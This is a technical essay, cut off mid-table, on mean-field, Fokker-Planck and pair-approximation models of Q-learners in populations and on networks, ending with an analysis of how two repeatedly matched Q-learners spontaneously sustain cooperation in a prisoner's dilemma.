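Suppose all estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.1 and m is 1. After the first round, a learner's stag estimate is 0.3 if it and its opponent both hunted stag, and 0 otherwise. Two learners who have just played each other therefore always have the same stag estimate. This correlation is perfect, as in the matching pair, but it does not affect their rewards because each plays somebody else in the next round. Among 2,000 learners, the probability that two picked at random have just played each other is 1/1,999.

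For an infinite population, *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) gives a formula for the joint distribution of k learners after a round. It uses the joint distribution of 2k learners before the round, which are the k learners and their k opponents. For example, the joint distribution of two learners after a round depends on that of four learners before it. If those four are independent, the two new states are also independent, because each depends on a separate pair. Learners that start out independent therefore stay independent after every round.

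*Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) shows where the independence assumption enters the equations. The learners in its model choose actions in proportion to accumulated rewards, and at each step two random learners play each other. Perepelitsa derives an equation for the distribution of one learner from the joint distribution of all N. Because a reward depends on both players, this equation contains the joint distribution of two learners, which Perepelitsa replaces with the product of their individual distributions. This step, called a closure, expresses an unknown correlation through known quantities. Models of Q-learners rely on the same closure, usually without writing down the joint distribution.

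In a population of N learners who each meet m random opponents per round, the covariance that one round creates between two given learners is of order 1/N for any m, so raising m does not undermine the independence assumption. The two learners meet more often when m is larger, with a probability of about m/N per round, but each meeting determines only 1/m of a learner's reward.

### The model without fluctuations

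Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, reduced such a population to three equations. They begin with one Q-learner that uses the exponential choice rule with parameter β. Its estimate q(k) changes only when it plays action k, which has probability x_k, so the expected change is

α x_k (expected reward from k − q(k)).

The expected reward depends on the opponents' policies. Hu, Leung and Leung write each opponent's policy as the population's mean policy y plus a deviation, and then drop the deviation. With u(k,j) as the payoff from playing k against j, the expected reward becomes r_k, the sum of y_j u(k,j) over all actions j. The expected change, or drift, is

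μ_k = α x_k (r_k − q(k)).

They justify dropping the deviations by letting m grow, so that the deviations average out. But the formula for the drift is already correct for m = 1 in an infinite population, because an expected payoff is linear in the opponent's policy and the deviation of a randomly drawn opponent is zero on average.

The next step goes from one learner to the distribution of all of them. Let p(q,t) be the density of learners with estimates q at time t. With a single estimate, learners flow past the point q at a rate of p times μ. The share of learners between q and q + dq changes only because some flow in at one end and others flow out at the other. This gives ∂p/∂t = −∂(pμ)/∂q. With several actions there is one such term for each estimate:

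∂p/∂t = − Σ_k ∂(p μ_k)/∂q(k).

This is a continuity equation, which physicists use for quantities such as mass that move around without appearing or vanishing. The system is now closed, because the drift depends on y, and y is the average of the learners' policies over p.

The density has to be over estimates, because policies alone do not determine how Q-learners change. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) makes this point against the replicator equations, which much earlier work borrowed from evolutionary biology. Two learners with estimates (1, 0) and (3, 2) have the same policy, because the policy depends only on the difference between the estimates. If both play the first action and receive 2, their first estimates become 1.1 and 2.9, so the first learner now favours that action more and the second favours it less. The replicator equations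 also imply that a learner updates all its estimates in every round, when it updates only one. In one of the paper's comparisons, the replicator equation led to a completely different outcome from the simulations.

### Where the randomness disappears

The 2019 model drops the randomness when it counts how many learners cross a boundary, because it moves every learner with estimates q by exactly the expected amount. Taking the expected value is not in itself an approximation.

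In the first round of the stag hunt, the drift is 0.1 × 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.075 for both estimates, so the model moves every learner to about (0.075, 0.075), with the stag estimate first. With m = 1, a quarter of the real learners move to each of the points (0.3, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.1). The model's average is correct, but it represents four groups with different policies as one group of identical learners.

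Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, extend the continuity equation to other learning rules and state that it requires learners with the same internal parameters to receive exactly the same reward. This condition is reasonable for drivers on a congested road, whose travel times depend on everyone's choices together, but it fails when rewards come from a few random opponents.

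### Putting the fluctuations back

Leung and colleagues keep the drift and add the variance around it. With probability x_k the learner plays k, and its estimate changes by α(R − q(k)), where R is the average payoff from m opponents. Let s_k² be the variance of the payoff from a single random opponent. Then R has mean r_k and variance s_k²/m. The mean square of the change is α² x_k [(r_k − q(k))² + s_k²/m], and subtracting the square of the drift gives

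variance of the change in q(k) = α² x_k (1 − x_k)(r_k − q(k))² + α² x_k s_k²/m.

The term with x_k (1 − x_k) comes from the learner's random choice, which determines whether it updates q(k). The term with s_k²/m comes from the draw of opponents and is the only one that more opponents can reduce.

A learner's own estimates are also correlated with each other. It updates only one of them per round, so the product of two changes is always zero, and their covariance is minus the product of the drifts:

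covariance of the changes in q(k) and q(l) = −α² x_k x_l (r_k − q(k))(r_l − q(l)).

If both estimates are too low, a round that raises one of them leaves the other where it was, so the covariance is negative.

Leung and colleagues then treat the change per round as normally distributed with this mean and covariance. With one opponent it clearly isn't, as the four groups show, but the sum of many small changes comes close. Writing σ_kl for the covariances, with the variances as σ_kk, the density follows a Fokker-Planck equation:

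∂p/∂t = − Σ_k ∂(μ_k p)/∂q(k) + ½ Σ_k Σ_l ∂²(σ_kl p)/∂q(k)∂q(l).

The added terms describe diffusion, which spreads out learners who started with the same estimates. (The equation for Q-values in the 2022 paper lacks the factor ½, although the general form from which it comes includes it. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, print it with the ½ for learners with fixed neighbours.)

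The covariances in this equation are all between a single learner's estimates, with no term for covariance between two learners. Opponents' actions are still independent draws from y, and y still follows a deterministic path. Leung and colleagues therefore correct the treatment of noise within each learner but still assume independence between learners. That assumption is plausible in a large population with random rematching, but not if learners keep the same partner or neighbours. The diffusion also does not represent a chance imbalance that grows until it moves the whole population, as in the matching game with β = 4.

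### How much noise a few opponents add

When half the population hunts stag, a stag hunter receives 3 or 0 with equal probability from each opponent. The standard deviation of its average payoff is 1.5 with one opponent and 0.15 with 100. In the first round, the draw of opponents accounts for two thirds of the variance in the stag estimate with one opponent, and 2% with 100. The rest comes from the learner's own choice. That part shrinks as the estimate approaches the expected payoff, but the noise from the opponents persists because a constant learning rate gives the latest reward the same weight however long the learner has been playing.

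If the population stays at one half, the stag estimate eventually fluctuates around 1.5 with a variance of

α s²/((2 − α) m), where s is 1.5.

The table gives the resulting standard deviation for α = 0.1. It also gives the probability that a learner hunts stag if its stag estimate is one standard deviation too low or too high, its hare estimate is correct, and β is 2.

| Opponents per round | Standard deviation of the payoff | Standard deviation of the estimate | Probability of hunting stag |
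|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 33% or 67% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 45% or 55% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 48% or 52% |

The variance depends almost entirely on α/m, the ratio of the learning rate to the number of opponents, so dividing the learning rate by ten reduces this noise about as much as multiplying the number of opponents by ten. The drift-only model is therefore a good approximation for slow learners even if they meet one opponent at a time.

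Noise also changes the averages. Once the population has settled, the drift in q(k), averaged over all learners, must be zero. Rearranging this condition gives

r_k − average q(k) = (covariance of x_k and q(k) across learners) / (average x_k).

The right-hand side is positive because learners with a higher estimate of an action play it more often. The average estimate is therefore below the true expected payoff. A learner whose estimate is too low after bad luck seldom plays the action, so it corrects the mistake more slowly than a learner whose estimate is too high. With one opponent and half the population hunting stag, the gap is roughly 0.12 for stag and 0.01 for hare, whose payoffs vary less. In the drift-only model, all learners end up with the same estimates, so there is no gap.

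### What the simulations tested

Hu, Leung and Leung compared their 2019 model with simulations of 1,000 learners in four games, averaged over 100 runs. The curves for the average estimates largely coincided, but each learner had 50 or 999 opponents per round. In their stag hunt, hunting stag pays 4 or 0 against each opponent. When half the population hunts stag, the standard deviation of that payoff is 2 with one opponent but only 0.28 when averaged over 50. They note that research on norms commonly uses one opponent per round, but they did not test that case.

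In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published for the paper, one reviewer found the validation insufficient and the results uninformative, while another found these experiments very convincing. A third asked whether the equations hold only for a vanishing learning rate, and whether the second-order term in the opponents' deviations is negligible. That term is exactly zero, because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy. The question about the learning rate was more important, because a small α makes the missing fluctuations harmless when m is small.

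Three years later, Leung and colleagues tested small m with 100 simulations of 2,000 learners for each setting, using α = 0.1 and β = 2. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, rock-paper-scissors and hawk-dove, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of their opponent. The learners started either with all estimates at zero or with an estimate of 1 for the first action. With one or two opponents, the new model followed the average estimates more closely in every setting they show. In the stag hunt and hawk-dove, it also matched the values at which the estimates settled, which the 2019 model clearly did not match. The new model remained more accurate when every learner played all the others, because the learners still chose their own actions at random.

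Leung and colleagues also report that the share of learners who end up hunting stag falls as the number of opponents, m, grows, and that the population reaches the mixed equilibrium only as m goes to infinity. These populations started with all estimates at zero, so half the learners hunted stag at first. In the limit, both actions have a payoff of exactly 1.5, so the population stays at the equilibrium where it started. Leung and colleagues see a similar effect of m in hawk-dove.

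They do not explain why having fewer opponents should favour stag, and simple calculations suggest the opposite. With one opponent, the average probability of hunting stag after the first round is 49.93%. Unlucky estimates are also corrected slowly, which works against stag because its payoffs vary more. The large effect of m is easier to explain. The payoffs of stag and hare differ by the share hunting stag minus the share hunting hare, as the payoffs of A and B do in the matching game. The sensitivity L is therefore β/2, which equals 1 for β = 2. At this borderline value, almost nothing pulls the population back towards one half, so even a small bias can move it a long way.

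Researchers still use the drift-only equation. Wang, Hua and Liu apply it to learners on fixed networks with a learning rate of 0.4, and they simplify it further by replacing each learner's own probability of playing an action with the population average. This removes the link between a learner's estimate and how often it updates that estimate, and therefore the gap between estimates and payoffs. The error in their predicted cooperation rate is still only of order 0.01, and is largest with four neighbours and smaller with 10 or 16. However, they measured it in a game where cooperation improves a shared resource and a richer resource weakens the incentive to cooperate, so deviations tend to correct themselves. A game at or beyond the borderline would be a harder test.

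### Learners who start out different

Learners in a population may differ because they started with different estimates, as well as by chance. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ask whether such initial differences last in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*. Their learners track regrets instead of Q-values. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the learner's current policy. Each learner keeps a running average of its regrets for each action and favours actions with high averages. The learners belong to several large populations, and each learner's payoff is an average over everyone in the neighbouring populations.

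Under these assumptions, the variance of the regrets within a population falls as 1/t² in any game. All members receive the same feedback, so the difference between any two members' running averages shrinks in proportion to 1/t as their starting values lose weight. In simulations of six games with 100 learners per population, the learners converged on a common policy, and they took longer when they had started further apart.

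The initial spread can still affect the outcome. Hu, Hu and colleagues show that the rate at which the average regret changes also depends on the variance, so two populations with the same average but different spreads can develop differently. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the simulations suggest that the spread may influence which equilibrium the populations reach.

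The 1/t² law depends on the shared feedback. If each learner calculated its regrets from m random opponents, its running average would also contain independent noise, whose variance falls only as 1/(mt), so the differences would vanish more slowly. For Q-learners with a constant learning rate, Hu, Hu and colleagues note that differences generally remain. In the drift-only model, these differences would fade once the mean policy had settled, because every learner's estimates move towards the same expected payoffs. With few opponents, sampling noise keeps creating new differences, so differences persist even if all the learners start with the same estimates.

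## Fixed neighbours and the correlations between them

When a population rematches at random, two learners who have just played each other are strongly correlated but unlikely to meet again. On a fixed network they meet in every round, so what each has learned from the other keeps affecting the rewards of both. Adding agents elsewhere in the network does not weaken this effect.

### Why a larger network does not help

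The matching game shows how quickly the correlation appears. Suppose each Q-learner has k neighbours, and no two neighbours share a third. All estimates start at zero. In the first round every learner tosses a fair coin, and its reward is the share of its neighbours who chose the same action. Count A as +1 and B as −1, and write s for a learner's action and m for the average action of its neighbours. After the update, its estimate of A exceeds its estimate of B by

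d = α (s + m)/2.

A learner's action enters its own d and, with weight 1/k, each neighbour's d. The correlation between the d values of two neighbours is therefore 2/(k + 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the network. It is 1 for a pair, 0.4 with four neighbours, 0.18 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. After one round these preferences are weak, so the next actions are only slightly correlated. But neighbours who prefer the same action match more often, which strengthens both preferences.

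After t rounds, a learner's state depends only on learners at most t steps away, so two learners more than 2t steps apart are still independent. In a large network where everybody has four neighbours, two learners picked at random are almost always far apart. Such a population is therefore chaotic in Kac's sense, like the population of fixed pairs, even though learners who play each other are correlated.

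If the number of neighbours grows with the population, the correlation between neighbours disappears. On the complete graph, where all agents are neighbours, it is about 3/N after the first round. *Interacting stochastic processes on sparse random graphs* (Ramanan, 2024) surveys results for random graphs in which the average number of neighbours grows without limit, and a typical agent has the same mean-field limit as on the complete graph. In sparse graphs, where the average number of neighbours stays bounded, neighbours remain correlated in the limit.

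Ramanan illustrates the difference with the voter model, in which agents copy the opinions of random neighbours. Each agent has three neighbours in a tree and starts with opinion 1 with probability 0.3. Because agents only copy, the probability of holding opinion 1 stays at 0.3 for every agent, so the mean-field model gets the marginals right. But it also treats neighbours as independent, and so predicts a constant 37% probability that an agent agrees with exactly two of its three neighbours. In simulations this probability changes as neighbours copy each other, and the mean-field curve fits badly. Ramanan reports that ad hoc refinements that include some correlation are also inaccurate.

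### From single agents to pairs and triples

To see where the independence assumption enters the equations, take a simple rule. Every agent has k neighbours. A defector starts to cooperate at a rate λ for each cooperating neighbour, and a cooperator returns to defecting at rate 1. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let P(DC) be the probability that a random agent defects while a given neighbour cooperates. Then

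dx/dt = λ k P(DC) − x.

This equation is exact in a large population, but it contains the unknown P(DC). Since P(DC) = x − P(CC), an equation for cooperating pairs would supply it:

dP(CC)/dt = 2λ P(DC) + 2λ (k − 1) P(CDC) − 2 P(CC).

The new unknown P(CDC) is the probability that an agent defects while two given neighbours cooperate. It appears because the defector in a mixed pair may respond to a neighbour outside the pair. The equation for triples contains groups of four, and so on. Epidemic models have the same structure, with infection in place of cooperation. *Theoretical and numerical considerations of the assumptions behind triple closures* (2019) describes how the equations for single agents depend on pairs, and those for pairs on triples. More generally, *Mean-field models of dynamics on networks via moment closure* (2021) explains that, when only neighbours interact, the equations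 for groups of m agents involve groups of m and m + 1.

In games, the equations can require larger groups from the start. *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) places agents on a ring, where each plays both neighbours. An agent that revises its action alone responds to two neighbours, so the equations need groups of three. Sometimes two neighbours revise together and change their actions only if neither loses and at least one gains. Their payoffs also depend on the agents on either side of the pair, so the equations for joint revisions need groups of four.

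A full description of a pair of Q-learners requires the joint distribution of both agents' estimates, not just their actions, because two agents who both cooperate may have different estimates. This distribution already has four dimensions when each learner has two actions.

### Two ways to close the equations

The mean-field closure stops the hierarchy at single agents by treating neighbours as independent, so that

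P(DC) ≈ (1 − x) x.

The pair approximation keeps the pair probabilities and assumes that an agent's neighbours are independent of each other once we know the agent's own action. For an agent b with neighbours a and c,

P(abc) ≈ P(ab) P(bc) / P(b).

This is conditional independence, with the agent in the middle taking the place of the shared cause.

Suppose half the agents cooperate, and a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.8. Then P(CC) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and P(CD) is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. P(DC) is also 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for P(DD). The table compares the two closures.

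| Probability | Mean field | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator's neighbour cooperates | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A defector's neighbour cooperates | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Two neighbours both cooperate | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| An agent and two given neighbours all cooperate | 0.125 | 0.32 |
| An agent defects and two given neighbours cooperate | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| At least three of a cooperator's four neighbours cooperate | 0.31 | 0.82 |
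| At least three of a defector's four neighbours cooperate | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With k = 4 and λ = 1, the mean-field closure gives dx/dt = 4 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, so cooperation appears to spread. With the true pair probability, dx/dt = 4 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, so cooperation actually declines. Under this rule, cooperation can spread only where a defector has a cooperating neighbour, and clustering makes such pairs rarer.

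In a prisoner's dilemma, clustering helps cooperators instead. Suppose two cooperators each get 1, two defectors each get 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1.45 and the cooperator loses 0.45. Under the mean-field closure, cooperators average 0.28 per neighbour and defectors 0.73. With the clustered pairs, cooperators average 0.71 and defectors 0.29.

*Exact and approximate moment closures for non-Markovian network epidemics* (2015) cites a result that the pair approximation is exact for epidemics in which people recover permanently, provided that the starting state is known with certainty and the network has no loops. In that model, someone who is still susceptible has never been infected and so cannot have passed the disease from one neighbour to another. But a learner who defects now may have cooperated earlier and influenced both neighbours, so their actions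 can remain correlated even when the learner's current action is known.

Even so, the pair approximation can work well. In the ring model of Das Bairagya and colleagues, a cooperator loses c for each neighbour and gives each neighbour b. An agent acting alone always prefers to defect. Two neighbouring defectors who switch together each gain b from the other and lose 2c, so they benefit when b exceeds 2c. These joint switches directly create correlated pairs. With b = 3 and c = 1, the mean-field prediction for the share of cooperators moves away from the simulation results as joint revisions become common, whereas the pair approximation stays within one standard deviation of those results at every frequency.

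### A limit cycle that the sparse networks lack

The choice of closure can also change whether a model predicts a steady level of cooperation. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, give every connection between two agents its own environment, which is either rich or depleted. Cooperation tends to make the environment rich, but defecting is always the better action in a rich environment, and cooperating is always better in a depleted one. The agents have no value estimates. An agent occasionally compares its average payoff with that of a random neighbour, and is more likely to copy the neighbour's action the higher the neighbour's payoff is relative to its own.

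Betz and colleagues compare the two closures with simulations on four networks: a complete graph of 1,000 agents, two random networks of 10,000 agents (one with ten neighbours per agent, the other with four), and a square lattice of 10,000 agents. The table shows the results when environments change slowly relative to actions and half the agents cooperate at first.

| Network | Mean field | Pair approximation | Simulations |
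|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Cycle between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection | Similar cycle | All cooperate or all defect after at most one cycle |
| Random, 10 neighbours | Same cycle | Smaller and faster cycle | Oscillations that die out |
| Random, 4 neighbours | Same cycle | Settles near 57% cooperation | Close to the pair approximation |
| Square lattice | Same cycle | Settles near 57% cooperation | Close to the pair approximation |

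The mean-field column is the same for every network because the model contains no information about the network. On the complete graph, the runs stop cycling because the cycle passes so close to full cooperation and full defection that chance eliminates one of the actions, and agents who only copy others cannot bring it back. This effect is unrelated to neighbours. With faster environmental change and weaker selection, the cycle stays further from these extremes, and the simulations on the complete graph keep oscillating much as the mean-field model predicts.

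The mean-field model can also predict two stable outcomes where a sparse network has one. When environments change quickly, populations on the complete graph end in full defection if they start with at most 20% cooperators, and in full cooperation if they start with at least 40%. On the random network with ten neighbours, cooperation rises from every starting point tested, even 1% cooperators. With four neighbours, the population moves towards an intermediate level of cooperation. The pair approximation reproduces both random-network results, although with four neighbours the simulated populations move more slowly than it predicts.

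These comparisons do not isolate the effect of correlation, because the pair approximation also accounts for the chance variation in payoffs that comes from having only a few neighbours. Since the copying rule is nonlinear, this variation makes the average copying probability differ from the probability at the average payoff. A model with four independent neighbours per agent would separate the two effects, but Betz and colleagues do not include one.

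### A pair approximation for Q-learners

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, study Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 square lattice. The payoffs are like those above, in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by b for each neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. Each learner observes how many agents in its neighbourhood cooperate, and keeps separate estimates for each number. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation and defecting lowers it. A learner's reward is mostly its own payoff when its neighbours have a low reputation, and mostly their average payoff when they have a high one.

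In simulations, nearly everybody cooperates for b up to 0.42, but cooperation collapses abruptly at slightly higher values. Near the transition, the outcome depends on the random starting configuration. At b = 0.47, some runs reach about 80% cooperation and others end in full defection. Cooperation survives if clusters of cooperators become large enough to grow before they shrink, and otherwise disappears.

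To derive a pair approximation, Zhao and colleagues eliminate the estimates. They assume that each learner's estimates have already adjusted to the rewards its current neighbourhood would produce. Cooperating then gives the higher reward if the average reputation of the neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

4b / (1 + 5b).

In the long run, their equations give cooperators a reputation of 1 and defectors a reputation of 0, so this average is the share of neighbours who cooperate. For b = 0.45 the threshold is 0.55, so at least three of the four neighbours must cooperate. In the example with half the agents cooperating, 31% of cooperators have such a neighbourhood under the mean-field closure, compared with 82% under the pair approximation. A cluster can therefore sustain itself in the pair approximation at an overall level of cooperation that looks too low in the mean-field model.

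The resulting equations reproduce the abrupt transition near b = 0.45 and the dependence on starting conditions, but this close match is weaker evidence than it appears. The threshold is three cooperating neighbours for every b from 1/3 to 1, so if agents always chose the action with the higher reward, the equations would predict the same outcome across this range. The predicted transition at 0.45 therefore depends on how sharply agents respond to a difference in rewards. Zhao and colleagues set this sensitivity to 25, but the simulated learners have no such parameter.

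The treatment of learning is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues justify it by the small learning rate of 0.1, which makes the estimates change slowly, but the estimates can be eliminated only if they adjust quickly. In runs that end in defection, learners rarely see neighbourhoods with many cooperators, and their estimates for such neighbourhoods largely keep their random starting values. Cooperation in the simulations requires a low learning rate and a high weight on future rewards, neither of which appears in the pair equations. The approximation shows that clustering can support cooperation, but it does not explain how the learners come to cooperate.

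### What ignoring the correlations costs

Wang, Hua and Liu's model tracks the distribution of estimates but leaves out the correlations between neighbours, and it predicts cooperation with only small errors. They tested it on random networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, random networks with independently placed connections, networks with a few highly connected agents, and random geometric graphs, which connect agents who are close together in space, running 100 simulations for each setting. The errors generally fall as the population grows. Since a larger population does not weaken the correlation between neighbours, at least part of the measured error must come from the finite number of agents.

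The share of cooperation is a poor measure of the correlations' effect. The shared resource grows when θ times the share of cooperation exceeds the share of defection, and θ is 2 in the standard setting. If the resource settles between empty and full, the share of cooperation must therefore be 1/3, however the neighbours are correlated, and any lasting effect of the correlations has to appear in the level of the resource.

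This effect could be large. With the exponential choice rule and β = 2, learners cooperate a third of the time if their estimate for cooperating is 0.35 below their estimate for defecting. If neighbours are independent and estimates equal expected rewards, the payoffs produce this gap when the resource is at 0.63 of its maximum. If a cooperator's neighbour instead cooperates with probability 0.40 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.30, the resource has to reach 0.76 of its maximum to produce the same gap. Wang and colleagues find their most visible discrepancy in the resource on random geometric graphs, and suggest strong local correlations as a possible cause. They expect their model to be less accurate in sparse networks with such correlations or with separate communities.

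### Where the pair approximation fails

The pair approximation describes a network only by how many neighbours each agent has, so it is the same for the square lattice and the random network with four neighbours. In Betz and colleagues' simulations with fast environmental change, it fits the lattice less well than the random network. The lattice has many short loops, so two neighbours of an agent can influence each other without going through that agent, and they are not independent even when the agent's action is known. The shortest possible loop is a triangle. *Data-Driven Optimal Closures for Mean-Cluster Models* (2022) notes that two fifths of all connected triples on a triangular lattice are triangles, and describes closures that treat triangles separately from open chains.

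Other errors arise when agents have few neighbours or different numbers of neighbours. Kitching and Galla (2024), in *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games*, simulate 10,000 agents who consider switching only if all the neighbours they consult use the other action. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, the pair approximation fits well. On two kinds of random network where that number varies, it predicts the right final state but underestimates how fast the population reaches it, especially when the average number of neighbours is small.

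A pair approximation also contains no information about cluster size. In the example above, the correlation between neighbours is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Along a chain of agents, the approximation multiplies the correlation by 0.6 at each further step, giving 0.36 at two steps and 0.006 at ten. A lattice divided into large blocks of cooperators and defectors can have much stronger correlations at that distance. Cluster size matters for the learners of Zhao and colleagues because it determines whether a cooperative cluster grows. It would matter in the same way for rival conventions, for example among language-model agents on a network.

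### The limit keeps a neighbourhood

In the usual mean-field limit, one typical agent responds to the distribution of the population. In *Local weak convergence for sparse networks of interacting processes*, Lacker, Ramanan and Wu (2019) derive a rigorous limit for sparse networks that also includes the typical agent's neighbours.

As some networks grow, the probabilities of the possible surroundings and starting states within r steps of a randomly chosen agent converge for every fixed r. The surroundings then approach those in a limiting network, which is usually infinite. For a growing ring, the limit is an infinite line, and for random networks in which every agent has four neighbours, it is an infinite tree with four branches at every agent. For such networks, Lacker and colleagues prove that, if the update rule is sufficiently regular, the behaviour of the agent and its surroundings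 converges to that of the same system on the limiting network. Each agent's next state may depend on its current state, its neighbours' states and its own random draw. A Q-learner has this form if its state includes its latest action.

Under a slightly stronger condition on how the networks converge, the distribution of states across the whole population also approaches a non-random limit. Ramanan explains that this happens if the surroundings of two randomly chosen agents become independent, as they do when the agents are far apart. Neighbours no longer need to become independent of each other.

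Keeping the neighbourhood makes the model much larger. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) defines the mean field as a distribution over entire neighbourhoods, including the state of every agent in them. In *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025) note that an exact prediction t rounds ahead needs all possible surroundings up to t steps away, and that their number can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. Leaving out highly connected agents would not solve this. In one typical kind of network, agents with more than five neighbours make up only 4% of the total but account for about a third of all connections.

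Fabian and colleagues therefore track agents with different numbers of neighbours separately, grouping the most connected ones together, but still draw an agent's neighbours independently of its own state. They compare predicted and simulated distributions of states in an infection model on eight real networks, including email and YouTube contacts. Their error is 1.6% to 5% of the largest possible error, compared with 4% to 28% for two earlier mean-field models designed for denser networks. A version that needs more computation, because it tracks an agent's state jointly with its neighbours' states, lowers the error by a further 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points on seven of the eight networks. In this model, accounting for how many neighbours each agent has brings most of the improvement, and accounting for the correlation between neighbours brings less. However, these agents follow set policies,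 and agents who learn from the same neighbours in every round have more opportunity to become correlated.

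## Two learners who keep playing each other

A learner with a single neighbour meets the same opponent in every round, so these pairs are the most likely to become correlated. In the matching game, this correlation determines which of several equilibria a pair reaches. It can also matter in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the only Nash equilibrium there is for both to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that two simple Q-learners can cooperate most of the time, through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling.

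### The game and the learners

Two players, Alice and Bob, each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both contribute, each ends up with 2g. If only one does, the contributor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither does, both keep their 2. Contributing counts as cooperating. It costs the contributor 2 − g and gives the other player g, whatever the other does. The payoffs are therefore additive, so at a given level of cooperation, correlation between the players' actions changes the reward for each action but not the average payoff.

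The learners are ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, a learner takes its preferred action, which is the one with the higher estimate. Otherwise it picks one of the two actions at random, so it plays the other action with probability ε/2. It updates only the estimate of the action it just played. It stores two estimates and no record of past play, so it cannot adopt a strategy such as punishing a defection in the next round.

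Banchio and Mantegazza's learners also account for future rewards by adding their highest current estimate, multiplied by the discount factor γ, to each reward. This term is the same for both actions, so it does not affect which one has the higher estimate in the long run. The calculations below omit it by setting γ to zero.

### One cycle of cooperation and defection

Take g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that both learners prefer to cooperate. Each receives 3.6 when both cooperate. In one round out of twenty, a learner tries defection, and it usually receives 3.8 because the other cooperates. Its estimate of the payoff from defection slowly rises until it exceeds its estimate for cooperation.

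Suppose this happens to Alice first. Bob now gets only 1.8 from cooperating, so his estimate of cooperation's value drops quickly and he starts to defect as well. From then on, each of them gets 2 from defecting, and their estimates of defection's value fall too.

Cooperating would earn even less, only 1.8 against a defector. But the learners now cooperate in only one round out of twenty, so their estimates of cooperation stay close to what it earned when both were cooperating. After a short phase of joint defection, both learners again estimate that cooperation earns more than defection. They return to it at nearly the same time, so it earns 3.6 again and their outdated estimates become accurate.

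This cycle requires the same two learners to keep playing each other. With random rematching, Alice's defection would lower many opponents' estimates, and none of them would return to cooperation together with her.

### Independent actions, joint estimates

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the cycle with a continuous-time limit. They let the learners update n times as often and make each update 1/n as large. As n grows, the randomness averages out, and the estimates follow deterministic equations over any bounded period in which the learners' preferences stay the same.

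These equations have the same form as the drift-only model of Hu, Leung and Leung, but the expected reward is now against one opponent, whose policy depends on that opponent's current estimates, instead of against the population's average policy. Banchio and Mantegazza thus treat the two actions as independent given the estimates, and they follow all four estimates jointly. A mean-field model would instead average over the opponent's estimates.

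The paper solves the equations for learners who start with the same estimates and therefore always prefer the same action. While they prefer cooperation, the estimate for defection gains on the estimate for cooperation, and while they prefer defection, the reverse happens. In the limit, the cycles shrink to a single point where the two estimates are equal, and the learners divide their time between the two preferences so that the changes cancel.

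For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, this point is at an estimate of 3.51. The table shows how fast the estimates change there, in multiples of the learning rate.

| Both learners prefer | Estimate of cooperation | Estimate of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | +0.0006 | +0.010 |
| Defection | −0.08 | −1.35 |

While both learners prefer defection, the average reward is 1.89 for cooperating and 2.09 for defecting. Cooperation's estimate still falls about 17 times more slowly than defection's, because the learners rarely update it. One round of joint defection restores what cooperation loses in about 134 rounds of joint cooperation, so the learners prefer cooperation about 99% of the time.

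### How much correlation cooperation needs

A short calculation gives the same result without the differential equations. Let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates in a round in which the learner cooperates, and b the probability that it cooperates in a round in which the learner defects. Cooperating then earns g + ga on average, and defecting earns 2 + gb. The two are equal if

a − b = (2 − g)/g.

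For g = 1.8, the required gap between a and b is 0.11. If the learners' estimates are independent, their actions are too, so a equals b. Defecting then earns 2 − g more than cooperating at any level of cooperation. A mean-field model therefore predicts defection for every g below 2.

The gap that synchronised learners can produce has a limit, because they experiment independently. Let τ be the share of time in which both prefer cooperation. A learner cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2 during that time and ε/2 otherwise, so the covariance between the two learners' cooperation is τ(1 − τ)(1 − ε)². Dividing this by the variance of one learner's cooperation gives the gap:

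a − b = τ(1 − τ)(1 − ε)² / [τ(1 − τ)(1 − ε)² + (ε/2)(1 − ε/2)].

It is largest at τ = 1/2, where the denominator is 1/4 and the gap is (1 − ε)². Cooperation can therefore last only if (1 − ε)² exceeds (2 − g)/g, or

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g),

which is Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold. Below it, two values of τ produce the required gap. For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 they are 0.993 and 0.007. At the lower value any small difference between the two estimates grows, so the learners do not stay there. The table gives the stable solution for several values of g.

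| g | Gap required | Highest exploration rate ε | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | None (just above the threshold) |
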